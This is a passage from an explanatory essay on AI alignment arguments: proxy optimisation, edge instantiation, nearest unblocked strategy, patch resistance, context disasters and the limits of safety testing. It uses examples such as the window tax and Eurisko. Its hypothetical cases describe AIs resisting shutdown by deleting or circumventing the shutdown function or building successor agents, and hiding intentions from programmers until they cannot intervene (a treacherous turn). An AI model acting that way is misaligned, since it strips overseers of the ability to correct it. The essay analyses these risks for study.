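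A corner in this geometry does not have to be strange. A policy at a corner might always brake at a red light, or never brake at one. The true reward is also linear, so at least one of the policies that maximise it is at a corner too. The model explains why optimisation ends at an extreme and why that extreme can be the wrong one, but it doesn't predict whether designers would find it weird.

### When the loss has no limit

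Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove more general versions of the budget result. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and V rises with each of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and more of any attribute uses up more of the allowance. Each attribute has a minimum. The designers give a robot a score that rises with some attributes and leaves out the others.

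Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the allowance. The robot could use that to raise an attribute that counts towards the score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such a state may even be optimal. Their main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for optimising any incomplete score to push V below any level, however low, if just one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for each level of V, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded region. In plainer terms, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

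One example of the model is a system that recommends content online. V is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four numbers can total at most 100. The designers use only revenue and engagement quality as the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system increases the proxy, V rises at first, levels off and then falls.

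The paper treats this as a case of the main theorem, but the formulas give a milder result. The highest possible V is 20, with 5 of each attribute. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a V of 14.1. Pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use more of the allowance, because squares of negative numbers are positive, so the robot has no reason to do it. The example shows that optimizing a proxy can take resources from the attributes it omits, but the loss here is limited.

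The model also assumes that every attribute competes for the same allowance. That is plausible for a system working at the limit of what is physically possible, where everything uses some energy or space. A weaker system may never reach that limit. In the budget example, every change up to (8, 2) was an improvement, so a system that could go no further would only have made things better.

### Optima in the middle and harmless extremes

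Engineers often expect the best design to avoid extremes. Akin's eighth law of spacecraft design is "In nature, the optimum is almost always in the middle somewhere". The mathematician John D. Cook contrasts this with linear programming, where the optimum is always at a corner. He suggests that when a model's optimum is extreme, an unrealistic feature of the model may be the cause. A reader of his post recalls the physicist Richard Feynman's advice to choose gears from the middle of the catalogue, because those with the most teeth are hard to make and those with the fewest break easily.

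This mostly concerns V, though it sounds like an objection to edge instantiation. A good gear has to be both strong and easy to make, so the best one is a compromise. A proxy that counts only teeth would give the highest score to the gear with the most teeth in the catalogue. An engineer who got that answer would suspect that the model had left something out and would correct it, but a system that simply acts on its score would order the gear.

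Diminishing returns don't fix the proxy either if they apply only to V. They usually explain why the best option is a moderate one, but they are also part of the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give for unlimited losses. As an attribute grows, each further increase adds less value for the resources it uses, so increasing the attributes in the score can't make up for continually reducing an omitted one. Their proof also requires some technical conditions, including that V is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute.

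The objection is stronger when the proxy has diminishing returns and covers everything that matters, even crudely. The proxy 2√a + √b met both conditions, and its maximum was moderate and fairly good. The theorems support edge instantiation for scores that omit whole attributes, but they don't establish how many learned scores do this.

Some extremes are also what people want. Another of Cook's readers, who knows chemistry, gives the example of a reaction whose product is totally insoluble. This extreme is ideal because the product drops out of the solution as it forms, which drives the reaction towards completion.

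Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that bad extremes are nevertheless the typical result when a very capable system optimises a fixed score over outcomes. They compare two robots. One acts at random and is safe because it is incompetent; it probably falls over and lies there. The other is extremely capable and maximises a random score over camera images. It would rearrange the world into whatever scene happened to score highest, and Marklund and colleagues expect that to be a disaster.

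Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information about V that the proxy must contain if results are to stay above a safety threshold. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the minimum is

(1 / p) × D(v, s).

Here p is the probability that any particular outcome is attainable, s is the probability that it is safe, and v is the success rate the designers require. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and s, so it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because the attainable outcomes aren't known in advance, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

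Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The formula gives a much smaller requirement, about 4 million bits (half a megabyte), if one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designers want a 50% success rate. Terabytes per outcome would require safe outcomes to be extremely rare.

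The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome is independent of the value of any other. Real values are more regular, since people who want the lights on at noon also want them on a minute later. An extended version lets groups of outcomes share a value, but the groups are still independent. To argue that grouping barely reduces the requirement, the paper considers the extreme case in which all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same circumstances. So the theorem makes precise what it would mean for bad extremes to be typical, but its conclusion depends heavily on how well a system can generalise about what people value.

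### Smiles

Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued about the same issue. Hibbard proposed in 2001 that simple machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

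The faces are tiny for the reason Russell gives. If the score counts smiles and ignores their size, the available matter limits the count. Halving each face's dimensions makes eight times as many from the same material, so the highest count comes from the smallest faces that still qualify. According to Arbital, the problem goes beyond ambiguity. If "smile" were merely vague, the machine might choose any of its possible meanings, but maximising the count systematically favours an extreme one.

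This assumes that the score adds up faces, which Hibbard's proposal did not specify. A score based on the average happiness of living people would not rise just because there were more people, although it would have extremes of its own.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it features a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn the difference.

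Yudkowsky (2006) answered in a mailing-list email, *Re: Two draft papers*, that the machine's intelligence doesn't matter if its score treats human smiles and molecular smiley faces alike. Early on, the machine can't make molecular faces, so nobody gets the chance to label one as "not a smile". His later essay *Magical Categories* gives the example of a machine that has seen three smiles labelled positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these labels, but so does one that also accepts molecular smileys, so which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises.

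This shows that Hibbard's machine could learn the wrong rule, but not that it probably would. Hibbard assumed that a sufficiently accurate recogniser would handle objects unlike anything in its training. Neither of them had evidence about how such a machine would generalise.

In his other argument, Yudkowsky assumes that Hibbard's machine recognises human smiles perfectly. The machine would still get the highest count by fixing people's faces in permanent smiles and making copies. It would be measuring smiles correctly, but smiles are the wrong target. Hibbard had already revised his proposal in 2004, so that people's agreement would keep updating the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce things that resembled people agreeing. The argument applies to any fixed sign of happiness that the machine can manufacture more easily than happiness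 itself.

### Options nobody considered

Hibbard evidently had not thought of molecular faces when he made his proposal. Being unforeseen is different from being extreme, and Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* defines it using two policy spaces. The designers consider one set of options, N. Within N, the option x has the highest U, and x is also good by V, so they conclude that a system maximising U will do something good. But the system searches a larger set, M, which contains x and another option, y, such that

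U(y) > U(x), while V(y) is much lower than V(x).

Even if the designers are right about every option in N, they are wrong to assume that the best option in N is also the best in M.

Yudkowsky's main example comes from a talk that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing sensory data over time. Compression means finding a shorter description of the data, as when one scientific law replaces a long table of measurements. He expected an AI with this goal to produce science and art.

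During the questions, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could score much higher by building a device that encrypts long, regular streams of 1s and 0s with a secret key and later reveals the key. A million encrypted bits look random, so the AI can't compress them until it has the key. They then shrink to a short description such as "a million 1s, encrypted with this key", for a gain of nearly a million bits. The device could then repeat this with a new key. No scientist makes discoveries at that rate, but nobody learns anything from the device.

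A reader of the Arbital article asks whether unforeseen maxima are any different from edge instantiation. Edge instantiation concerns where the option lies in the policy space, while unforeseen maxima concern what the designers had in mind, so either can occur without the other. For example, clipping a step tracker to a dog may surprise whoever set the goal, but taking the dog for an ordinary walk isn't extreme. If the score is the temperature of a room, turning the heating up to maximum is extreme, but everyone expects it.

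Yudkowsky links the two with a psychological claim. When people ask what would produce smiles or compression, they automatically look for normal options they would like, so they tend to miss options that are both strange and worthless. On this view, Schmidhuber overlooked the encryption device partly because it was so unattractive to him. *Magical Categories* makes the same diagnosis of Hibbard. The claim is plausible, but Yudkowsky supports it with a few cases he chose himself and doesn't compare them with cases where designers foresaw the problem.

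The compression story also suggests a partial defence. Yudkowsky found the bad option within minutes because he asked what would score highest, not what good things the score might encourage. A designer can ask the same question, or invite a critic to, and any bad option they find proves that the score is flawed. Failing to find one proves little, especially when the system searches far more options than people can imagine. According to Arbital, picturing all of such a system's possible strategies is not a trustworthy way to check it.

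### The cauldron

Even designers who foresee an extreme may struggle to remove it. In Arbital's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, a machine's owner tells it to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add four buckets of water and stop. The machine floods the workplace instead. The simplest explanation is that the score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. If the owner limits the machine to moving 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the rest.

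The owner could instead try *satisficing*, which means aiming for a result that is good enough. The new score is 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water earns nothing. But the machine can't be certain of success, and it maximises the expected score, which here equals the probability of success. Four buckets might give it a 99.9% chance, since someone could remove water or a part could fail. Building more machines that keep refilling the cauldron raises the chance to 99.99%, so the machine does that and floods the room anyway.

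*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* finds the same problem in a factory that is supposed to make exactly 15 widgets. If the number produced is v and the score is −(v − 15)², the expected score is

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

An ordinary factory can bring the second term to zero by averaging 15. It can improve the first only by making production more predictable, for instance by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. The post concludes that a powerful AI would have an incentive to take over the world. The formula shows that more control helps whenever it reduces the variance, but it doesn't account for the downsides of gaining that control.

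Penalties matter in the cauldron story too. The flood raises the expected score by only 0.0009. If the score deducted even a thousandth of the value of a full cauldron for flooding the room, the machine would stop at four buckets. Flooding scores highest because the score gives no weight to a dry floor. This is Russell's omitted variable again, except that the machine sacrifices it to gain certainty rather than water. A deduction for wet floors would still leave out anything else the machine could use up to gain certainty.

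Yudkowsky then considers a machine that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. This rule no longer favours the flood over the four buckets, but both plans pass. The outcome depends on which plan the machine evaluates first. An earlier stage may rank plans by another measure, such as how little disk space they take, and happen to put the flood first. The machine might also build a second machine that maximises the score, because that plan would also pass.

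These possibilities show that a "good enough" threshold can't guarantee a moderate plan, but not that a flood is likely. A machine that started with the plans people normally use to fill cauldrons would reach the four buckets long before it considered a flood, and Arbital doesn't estimate how often some hidden stage would favour an extreme plan.

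## Why does a ban on one option lead to a similar one?

The cauldron machine that got round its 50-kilogram limit by building helpers is an example of nearest unblocked strategy. The limit ruled out one way of flooding the room, but more water still scored higher.

### Rounds of patching

Arbital describes the pattern as a series of rounds. In round i, the system maximises a utility function Uᵢ, and the best option within its reach is Xᵢ. The designers dislike Xᵢ, so they write a penalty Pᵢ and add it to the score:

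Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ.

The penalty Pᵢ is negative for the options that the patch covers and zero for all others. The system settles on a new option that seems acceptable to the designers. As the system becomes more capable, its policy space widens to include Xᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to the banned option Xᵢ but lies just outside the patch and so keeps its full score. The designers then write a penalty for Xᵢ₊₁, which starts the next round.

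Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that maximises human happiness, defined as a score over brain states. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. This encourages the programmers to give it more computing power, and its search then finds the option of giving people heroin.

| The AI plans to | The programmers add a penalty for |
|---|---|
| give people heroin | the AI administering heroin |
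| give people cocaine | the AI administering any drug on the prohibited list |
| research a new happiness drug that isn't on the list | the AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| build a separate machine to administer heroin | machines in general forcibly administering heroin |
| pay people to administer heroin | anyone administering such drugs without consent |
| advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

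After the last patch, the AI goes back to the landladies' garbage. It becomes more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it if it resists. It then notices it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates and look after their twitching bodies. No penalty would apply, because nobody would be administering a drug.

Until the end of the story, conditions favor the programmers. They spot each plan before the AI carries it out, and the AI neither deceives them nor resists their edits. Yudkowsky concedes that the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking new plans with its users indefinitely. A gap in the ban therefore leads to disaster only if the programmers can no longer write another patch by the time the gap matters.

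The story doesn't quite follow the scheme. The separate machine, the paid helpers and the advertisements each appear straight after the previous patch, with no calm period and no mention of new abilities. Presumably the AI could have done these things all along but ranked them slightly below the banned options. A patch exposes such substitutes at once, so the designers can patch again. The altered brains are more worrying because they become possible only later, so a test just after the last patch would have found the AI helpful.

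### Three preconditions

The Arbital article gives three conditions under which to expect this pattern. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that sensible developers would build a maximiser with ad hoc penalties. After an exchange with him, Yudkowsky promised to state the conditions.

One condition is that the system chooses actions by their consequences. If it gives people heroin because that makes them happy, then when heroin is banned it can switch to another action that also makes them happy. A simple dispenser with a line of code that releases heroin at noon wouldn't switch to anything if someone deleted the line, because it never compared ways of making people happy.

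The domain must also be too rich for the designers to list the substitutes. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition. A designer who forbids the centre square can check all eight remaining squares and confirm that none of them plays almost like the centre. Nobody can check every molecule, let alone every combination of molecules, machines and people, for much the same effect as heroin.

The remaining condition is that the system has no exact specification of what is valuable in the domain. Chess is too complex for anyone to list all the good moves, and a chess program searches. But the rules define checkmate exactly, so programmers can give the program the true goal and don't have to keep patching its definition of winning.

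An exact goal prevents the problem only if the system is also good at working out how to reach it. Yudkowsky gives the example of an early, weak chess program that keeps wasting its queen by moving it to the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that, it may start moving the queen to the left edge. Its target T, the definition of winning, is correct, but its estimate U of which moves lead to a win is poor. Improving the program would stop it wasting its queen, whereas a more capable happiness-maximiser would find more substitutes for heroin.

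### How near is "nearest"?

These conditions explain why a ban might miss a bad substitute, but not why the substitute would be close to the banned option. Whether it is close depends on how the score varies across options and how wide a range of them the ban covers.

Suppose the options lie along a line and the score has two peaks. Near 0, an option scores 100 minus its distance from 0. Near 50, it scores 90 minus its distance from 50. Without a ban, the search picks 0. The table shows what happens when the designers ban every option within some distance of a peak.

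| Ban | Best score left near 0 | Best score left near 50 | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 of 0 | 98 | 90 | just beyond 2 |
| Within 9 of 0 | 91 | 90 | just beyond 9 |
| Within 15 of 0 | 85 | 90 | 50 |
| Within 15 of 0 and within 2 of 50 | 85 | 88 | just beyond the ban around 50 |
| Within 15 of 0 and within 6 of 50 | 85 | 84 | just beyond the ban around 0 |

A ban narrower than 10 moves the search to the edge of the ban, and one wider than 10 moves it to the other peak. In the last row, the search returns to the edge of the first ban, which the designers may have thought was already dealt with.

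The search switches peaks when the ban reaches 10 steps because the first peak is 10 points higher than the second and the score falls by one point per step. If the score fell by 10 points per step, even the ban within 2 steps would leave a best score of only 80 near the first peak, and the search would move to the second peak. If similar options had unrelated scores, the next-best option could be anywhere. "Nearest" is therefore a good description when the score is smooth and the ban is narrow.

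The kind of search matters too. A procedure that improves its choice by small steps can't get from 15 to 50, because the score drops to 70 on the way. It would stay at the edge of the wide ban with a score of 85, while a planner that compared all the options would choose 50.

A penalty may also be too small to change which option the search picks. If the designers deduct 1 point from every option within 2 of the first peak, option 0 still scores 99 and wins. The search picks a different option only if the deduction exceeds 2 points. Similarly, the programmers' 100-point deduction for heroin works only if heroin leads the AI's next-best plan by less than 100 points.

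Whether the new choice is bad is a separate question that depends on which options are harmful. If the only harmful options are those within 2 of the first peak, the narrow ban removes them all. If everything within 20 is harmful, a ban within 2 achieves almost nothing, while a ban wide enough to cover the harm moves the search to 50, which the designers may never have examined. Patching keeps failing only if the harmful region is larger or more irregular than the bans. Yudkowsky expects this because of the complexity of value.

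The AI's plans are similar mainly in that they make people score highly for happiness. Heroin and cocaine affect the brain in different ways, and an advertising campaign isn't a drug. If "similar" meant only that the plans score highly, the claim that a ban leads to a similar option would be nearly a truism, since the search chooses whatever scores highly. The claim is informative only if it means that the substitute also keeps what the programmers objected to. If an AI switched from giving people heroin to telling them better jokes, it would still be pursuing happiness, but its programmers would say that the patch had worked.

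### Why the next patch may fail too

Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple solutions would only move it elsewhere. Yudkowsky traces most of the alleged cases to two sources.

One reason is that some subgoals are useful for almost any goal, so banning one way to achieve them leaves the AI with a reason to find another. Suppose programmers give an AI a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more if it keeps running. The programmers deduct a million points for deleting or obstructing the function, so the AI writes a second function that restarts it after a shutdown. They then deduct points for running after a shutdown, so the AI builds another agent to pursue its goals while it is off. Any goal that takes time could give the AI a reason to stay on.

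The other source is a target too complex for short rules. The programmers start with a score for smiling, and the AI proposes to fix people's lips in place with metal pins. They change the score to the brain states that usually produce smiles, and it proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes a genetic modification that raises the body's own opiates. They explain that people should experience events that naturally cause happiness, and it proposes to put everyone in a simulated world like the one in *The Matrix*. Each correction is sensible, but it only replaces one short description of happiness with another. Yudkowsky expects the point that scores highest on any short description to differ from the best point by V, much as the score that counted only one of two goods was highest where the other good was gone.

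The two sources need different remedies. A complete description of V would solve the smile problem, because the AI would then have no reason to prefer the pins or the Matrix. It wouldn't obviously solve the shutdown problem, because an AI with perfect values could also do more good by staying on, although its designers would have less reason to turn it off. Removing the incentive to stay on would solve the shutdown problem but not the smile problem.

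The sources also overlap. The shutdown patches fail partly because their wording covers less than the programmers intended. Under that wording, restarting after a shutdown doesn't count as preventing it, and another agent doesn't count as the same AI. The subgoal gives the AI a reason to prefer options the wording misses, but the wording misses them because "really stop" is hard to define.

Yudkowsky compares patching to an episode in the history of AI. Someone who hears a burglar alarm should suspect a burglar, but should stop if they then learn of an earthquake, since that can also set off the alarm. Researchers who tried to express such reasoning in formal logic needed ever more intricate systems of exceptions because they were using the wrong representation. A Bayesian network, which records what causes what and with what probability, produces all these inferences from one small model.

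This precedent is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's use of it suggests, because the patching stopped once researchers found a better representation. He doubts that human values have an equally compact one. Mathematical ability seems to have a common core, so a system that proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture without help could probably find Gödel's theorem too. He argues that values have many independent parts, so getting one right doesn't make the others right. But a system can learn a target that takes a long time to write down if it learns many of the parts together. The burglar example doesn't show whether that happens with values.

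### A tax on windows

Yudkowsky gives no detailed example for his comparison with people who keep to the letter of the law. The British window tax is one for which figures exist. From 1696 to 1851, the government taxed houses by their number of windows, which it treated as a sign of the occupants' wealth. Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, used local tax records to see how people responded.

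From 1747, a house with nine windows or fewer paid no window tax. A house with 10 to 14 windows paid 6 pence for every window, including the first nine. The tenth window therefore cost 60 pence, more than 1% of an average annual income. The rate rose again at 15 and at 20 windows. In 1761, Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows.

| Period | Number of windows just below a threshold | Houses with that number | Houses with one more |
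|---|---|---|---|
| 1747–1757 | 9 | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 1747–1757 | 14 | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 1747–1757 | 19 | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| 1761–1765 | 7 | 27.4% | 2.9% |

Only 3.0% of houses in the earlier sample had seven windows. The comparison is imperfect because most of the 496 houses in that sample were in Ludlow, near the Welsh border, while the 170 in the later one were in Wiltshire and Hampshire. In 1766, Parliament extended the tax to houses with seven windows, and the number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven fell by nearly two-thirds, according to a historian whom Oates and Schwab quote. That drop is harder to attribute to local building styles.

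The word "nearest" is almost literally correct here, because a household that wanted ten windows could avoid the tax by giving up one and would have gained nothing by giving up six more. The penalty was also finite, so some people paid it. In a simulation that Oates and Schwab fitted to the earlier sample, about 30% of households moved to 9 or 14 windows because of the tax. The others either paid for the number they chose or already had few enough windows to avoid the tax.

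Arbital concedes that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. But the window tax is better evidence than most cases of rule avoidance, because bricking up a window was legal and the pattern doesn't depend on deceit. The simulated households only choose the number of windows that leaves them best off after tax, and 21.9% of them choose exactly nine. This shows that maximising alone is enough to produce the cluster, though it isn't independent confirmation, because the researchers tuned the model to match the real houses.

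One patch to the window tax seems to have worked. Before 1747, people commonly boarded up windows and reopened them when the tax collector had gone. An act that year fined them 20 shillings for every window reopened without notice, at least 20 times the tax on it, and evasion apparently fell a great deal. Households could still reduce their tax by actually living with fewer windows, but this was worse for them than pretending to. Doctors later blamed the lack of ventilation for typhus and other diseases.

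Drug control is closer to Yudkowsky's story, and its bans resemble both the wide and the narrow ones in the two-peak example. According to TalkingDrugs' *Playing Whack-a-Mole*, China banned six chemical variants of the opioid fentanyl in 2015 and another 25 by 2019, when it banned the entire class. Drug Policy Facts' *Growth of Nitazenes on the Unregulated Market Predicted in 1975* quotes researchers who say that after a class-wide ban elsewhere in 2018, the illegal market began switching to opioids that the ban didn't cover. Many of these were nitazenes, which belong to a different chemical family. Seven of the ten synthetic opioids first reported to the United Nations drugs office (UNODC) in 2023 were nitazenes, and the other three were fentanyl variants. Wang (2025), in *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances*, reported that China then banned all nitazenes from July 2025 because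 officials had found new substitutes for substances they had listed a year earlier.

The order of events fits this explanation, but the bans may not be the only cause. Nitazenes are extremely potent and fairly easy to make, and researchers predicted their misuse for those reasons in 1975, long before any ban on fentanyl variants as a class.

### Eurisko's two fleets

People did the searching in these cases. Eurisko was a computer program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for the national tournament of *Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game with well over a hundred pages of rules. Each player spends a trillion credits on up to 100 ships and makes about 50 design choices for each type of ship.

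Most players brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko won easily with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Lenat's *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, describes its discoveries as loopholes in the rules, not insights into naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

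The organisers changed the rules for 1982. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) is a surviving draft of the changes. It proposes that a roll of twelve should always hit a fighter, because some ships were statistically impossible to hit, and that tournaments should drop the rules for repairing ships. Eurisko's fleet had relied on a tiny ship that no normal opponent could hit, which could hold the line while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs. The draft doesn't mention Eurisko, and it also objects to other players' tricks, such as using robots to get round a limit on pilots. In a note on the draft, a reviewer already points out that one of the new rules might let a player hide a huge battlecraft between two small fighters.

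In a companion article, Lenat describes two more tactics that the organisers stopped. Fighters normally needed a carrier to bring them to the battle, but his had just enough equipment to get there themselves, and they threw it away on arrival. The rules also required each fleet to keep some ships back as fuel tenders. His fleet used warships for this, so a damaged ship at the front could swap with a fresh one. For 1982, the organisers outlawed these fighters and slowed the swaps. Lenat says the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole allowed a damaged ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

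Eurisko won again in 1982, so the patches didn't remove the advantage of searching for loopholes. It is less clear that the new strategy was near the old one. Sinking a damaged ship somewhat resembles swapping it for a fresh one, since both get it out of the front line, but Lenat presents the self-sinking ship as a product of the new rules rather than a replacement for the swap. The fleet as a whole also changed drastically, from mostly slow, heavily armoured ships in 1981 to mostly very fast ships with no armour in 1982.

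Some features did carry over. The second fleet still had no large guns, and Eurisko reused a rule of thumb from the year before, that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The first fleet, for example, had 96 ships when the limit was 100, and most of them had slightly more than the minimum agility. Still, the case fits the two-peak example better than the idea of a search settling just outside a ban, because the rule changes made the old design so much worse that a distant one became the best available.

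Lenat also deserves some of the credit, because he understood the loopholes and helped to select them. He read the program's results about every 12 hours of running time, deleted rules he thought were mistaken and rewarded those he liked. He puts his own share of the 1981 win at about 60%. Eurisko found the self-transporting fighters more or less by accident and, by his account, didn't recognise how good they were.

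There was no third tournament to test another set of patches. Lenat told Johnson (1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*) that the organisers published the final rules for 1982 only about a week before the event. After he won anyway, they asked him not to come back and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

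## How do the claims combine into an argument about powerful AI?

Eurisko won the *Trillion Credit Squadron* tournament twice, but the organisers could rewrite the rules after its first win and threaten to end the tournaments after its second. Yudkowsky worries about a case where developers have no such chance to respond. In his argument, an AI system behaves well while it is weak and its developers fix the faults they see, but its worst fault appears only when they can no longer correct it. Arbital's *Context disaster* uses its title as the name for this pattern, in which a system behaves well over a narrow policy space but badly when the space widens or the system grows more capable.

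### The argument in six steps

Arbital spreads the reasoning over several articles. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Developers give a system a proxy, U, that differs in places from their true values, V, because V is too complex to write down or teach exactly.
2. While the system is weak, its policy space is narrow, and the options with the highest U are mostly good by V.
3. When a bad option does come out on top, the developers notice and patch it. Eventually the system behaves well in every test they run.
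4. The system becomes more capable, which widens its policy space.
5. In the wider space, the option with the highest U is one that U badly overrates. It is extreme, and no patch covers it.
6. By then the developers can't stop the system or change its score, so it carries out the option.

The complexity of value supports step 1. Nearest unblocked strategy explains why step 3 gives false reassurance. Each patch removes an option but leaves the system's reason for choosing it in place, so good test results show only that the patches cover the bad options the system can currently reach.

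Step 5 draws on all three claims. Goodhart's curse implies that the winning option's score is probably too high, and that the overestimate grows with the policy space. That alone doesn't make the option harmful, since with normally distributed errors a larger search finds better options as well as larger overestimates. The harm comes from edge instantiation, because the option with the highest score may sacrifice something people care about that the score omits. Nearest unblocked strategy explains why the old patches don't prevent this, though the new option needn't resemble a banned one and only has to lie outside the bans, like the distant second peak in the previous section.

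Steps 4 and 6 need other support. Step 6 relies on the subgoals from the previous section, such as staying switched on, which give a capable system a reason to resist correction. Without step 6, the developers could respond to step 5 with another patch if they noticed the problem before it did serious damage.

Arbital illustrates the whole sequence with a fable it calls extremely oversimplified. Programmers train an AI to produce smiles. Once it controls some simple robots, it learns that tickling people makes them smile, and the programmers change its goal to stop this. When it later discovers heroin, it hides its interest because they would change its goal again. In the end it turns every galaxy it can reach into tiny computers, too simple to feel anything, that run whatever meets its definition of happiness with the fewest resources.

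The steps don't specify how much capability is too much. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) introduces Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, a hypothesis close to the argument's conclusion. It holds that almost any goal people could specify would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it far enough. The forum post *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two versions. In the weak version, every such goal becomes fatal at some level of optimisation power, which may differ between goals, while in the uniform version a single level is enough for all of them.

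The difference matters because the weak version could be true even if, for every goal people actually use, the fatal level is beyond anything they could build. Anyone warning about a particular generation of AI needs a reason to think it is past the fatal level for its own goal. Most of the theorems in the earlier sections don't provide one, because they describe what happens in the limit.

### The condition for a context disaster

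Arbital calls the simplest kind of context disaster "more options, more problems" and gives a condition for it. Let N be the narrow policy space and M the wider one, as in the definition of an unforeseen maximum. The option x has the highest expected U in N, and y has the highest expected U in M. Let V = 0 stand for the result of never running the system. The condition then has three parts:

- The developers expect V(x) > 0.
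- The system's own model of the world also predicts V(x) > 0.
- Later, when M is available, the system's model predicts V(y) < 0.

Early on, the system and its developers both predict that its plan will turn out well for people, and the available evidence supports that prediction. The way options are scored never changes, but once the system has more options to choose from, the highest-scoring one is an option that people would regret.

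The zero point makes this condition demanding, because a new maximum can be worse than the old one without being a disaster. In the budget example where each good had some value by itself, moving everything to one good lowered V but left it above its starting value. If people would have stayed at that starting value without the system, running it still left them better off.

The third part also rules out harm caused by the system's ignorance. The system's model correctly predicts a result that people would hate, and the system goes ahead because it ranks options by U. Developers who could read that prediction before the system acted would therefore know to stop the system, however strange the plan. The prediction helps only if they can find it among everything else the system computes and still have the power to intervene.

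Arbital treats deliberate deception separately, using Bostrom's term "treacherous turn". Only the second part of the condition changes. The developers still expect V(x) > 0, but the system's model already predicts V(x) < 0, where x is a long-term plan to behave well until nobody can interfere and then do something else. A more detailed version of the formula splits V into time periods, so that the system predicts good results up to some date and bad ones afterwards. In the fable, the tickling illustrates the case of more options, and the heroin illustrates deception.

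A third group covers systems that go wrong for other reasons when they get more computing power. For example, an AI might work well while it considers only ordinary hypotheses about the world, but with more computing power it also considers very improbable ones in which its actions have astronomically large effects, and these come to dominate its decisions. Goodhart's curse, edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy mainly support the "more options" case. They help explain what a deceptive system would have to hide, but not why it would hide it.

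### Can tests rule it out?

The obvious reply is that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is dangerous before anyone releases it. The philosopher John Danaher, writing about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, called this the safety test objection. Arbital lists several ways such testing could fail even without a context disaster. The fastest project may have careless leaders, or developers may find that nothing they can build passes and lower their standards. The constrained environment may also leak, because the people watching the system connect it to the outside world.

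Arbital explains the main difficulty with an analogy. Drawing balls at random from one barrel gives a statistical guarantee about the next balls from that barrel, but none about a different barrel. A weak system and its more capable successor are like different barrels, so results from the first give no such guarantee about the second. Those results may still be informative, but how informative depends on what connects the two systems.

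Danaher was also troubled by Bostrom's answer to the objection. He wrote that if a dangerous AI would behave well during tests, it seems that no amount of empirical evidence could rule the danger out. Yudkowsky replies that this is true of one kind of evidence. Suppose a stranger is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday can't reassure you, because a philanthropist and a con man would both hand them over. A later dialogue, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, makes the same point with a financier, Bernie Bankman, whose payments to investors fit an honest scheme and a dishonest one equally well.

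An example with invented probabilities shows how much testing can still do. Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of being safe, a 45% chance of being openly bad, and a 5% chance of being bad and deceptive. An openly bad system has a 20% chance of failing each test, independently of the others, while safe and deceptive systems never fail. After 20 passes, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the system is safe to 90%. The probability that it is openly bad falls to about 1%, but the probability that it is deceptive rises to 9%. No number of further passes could raise the probability that it is safe above 91%.

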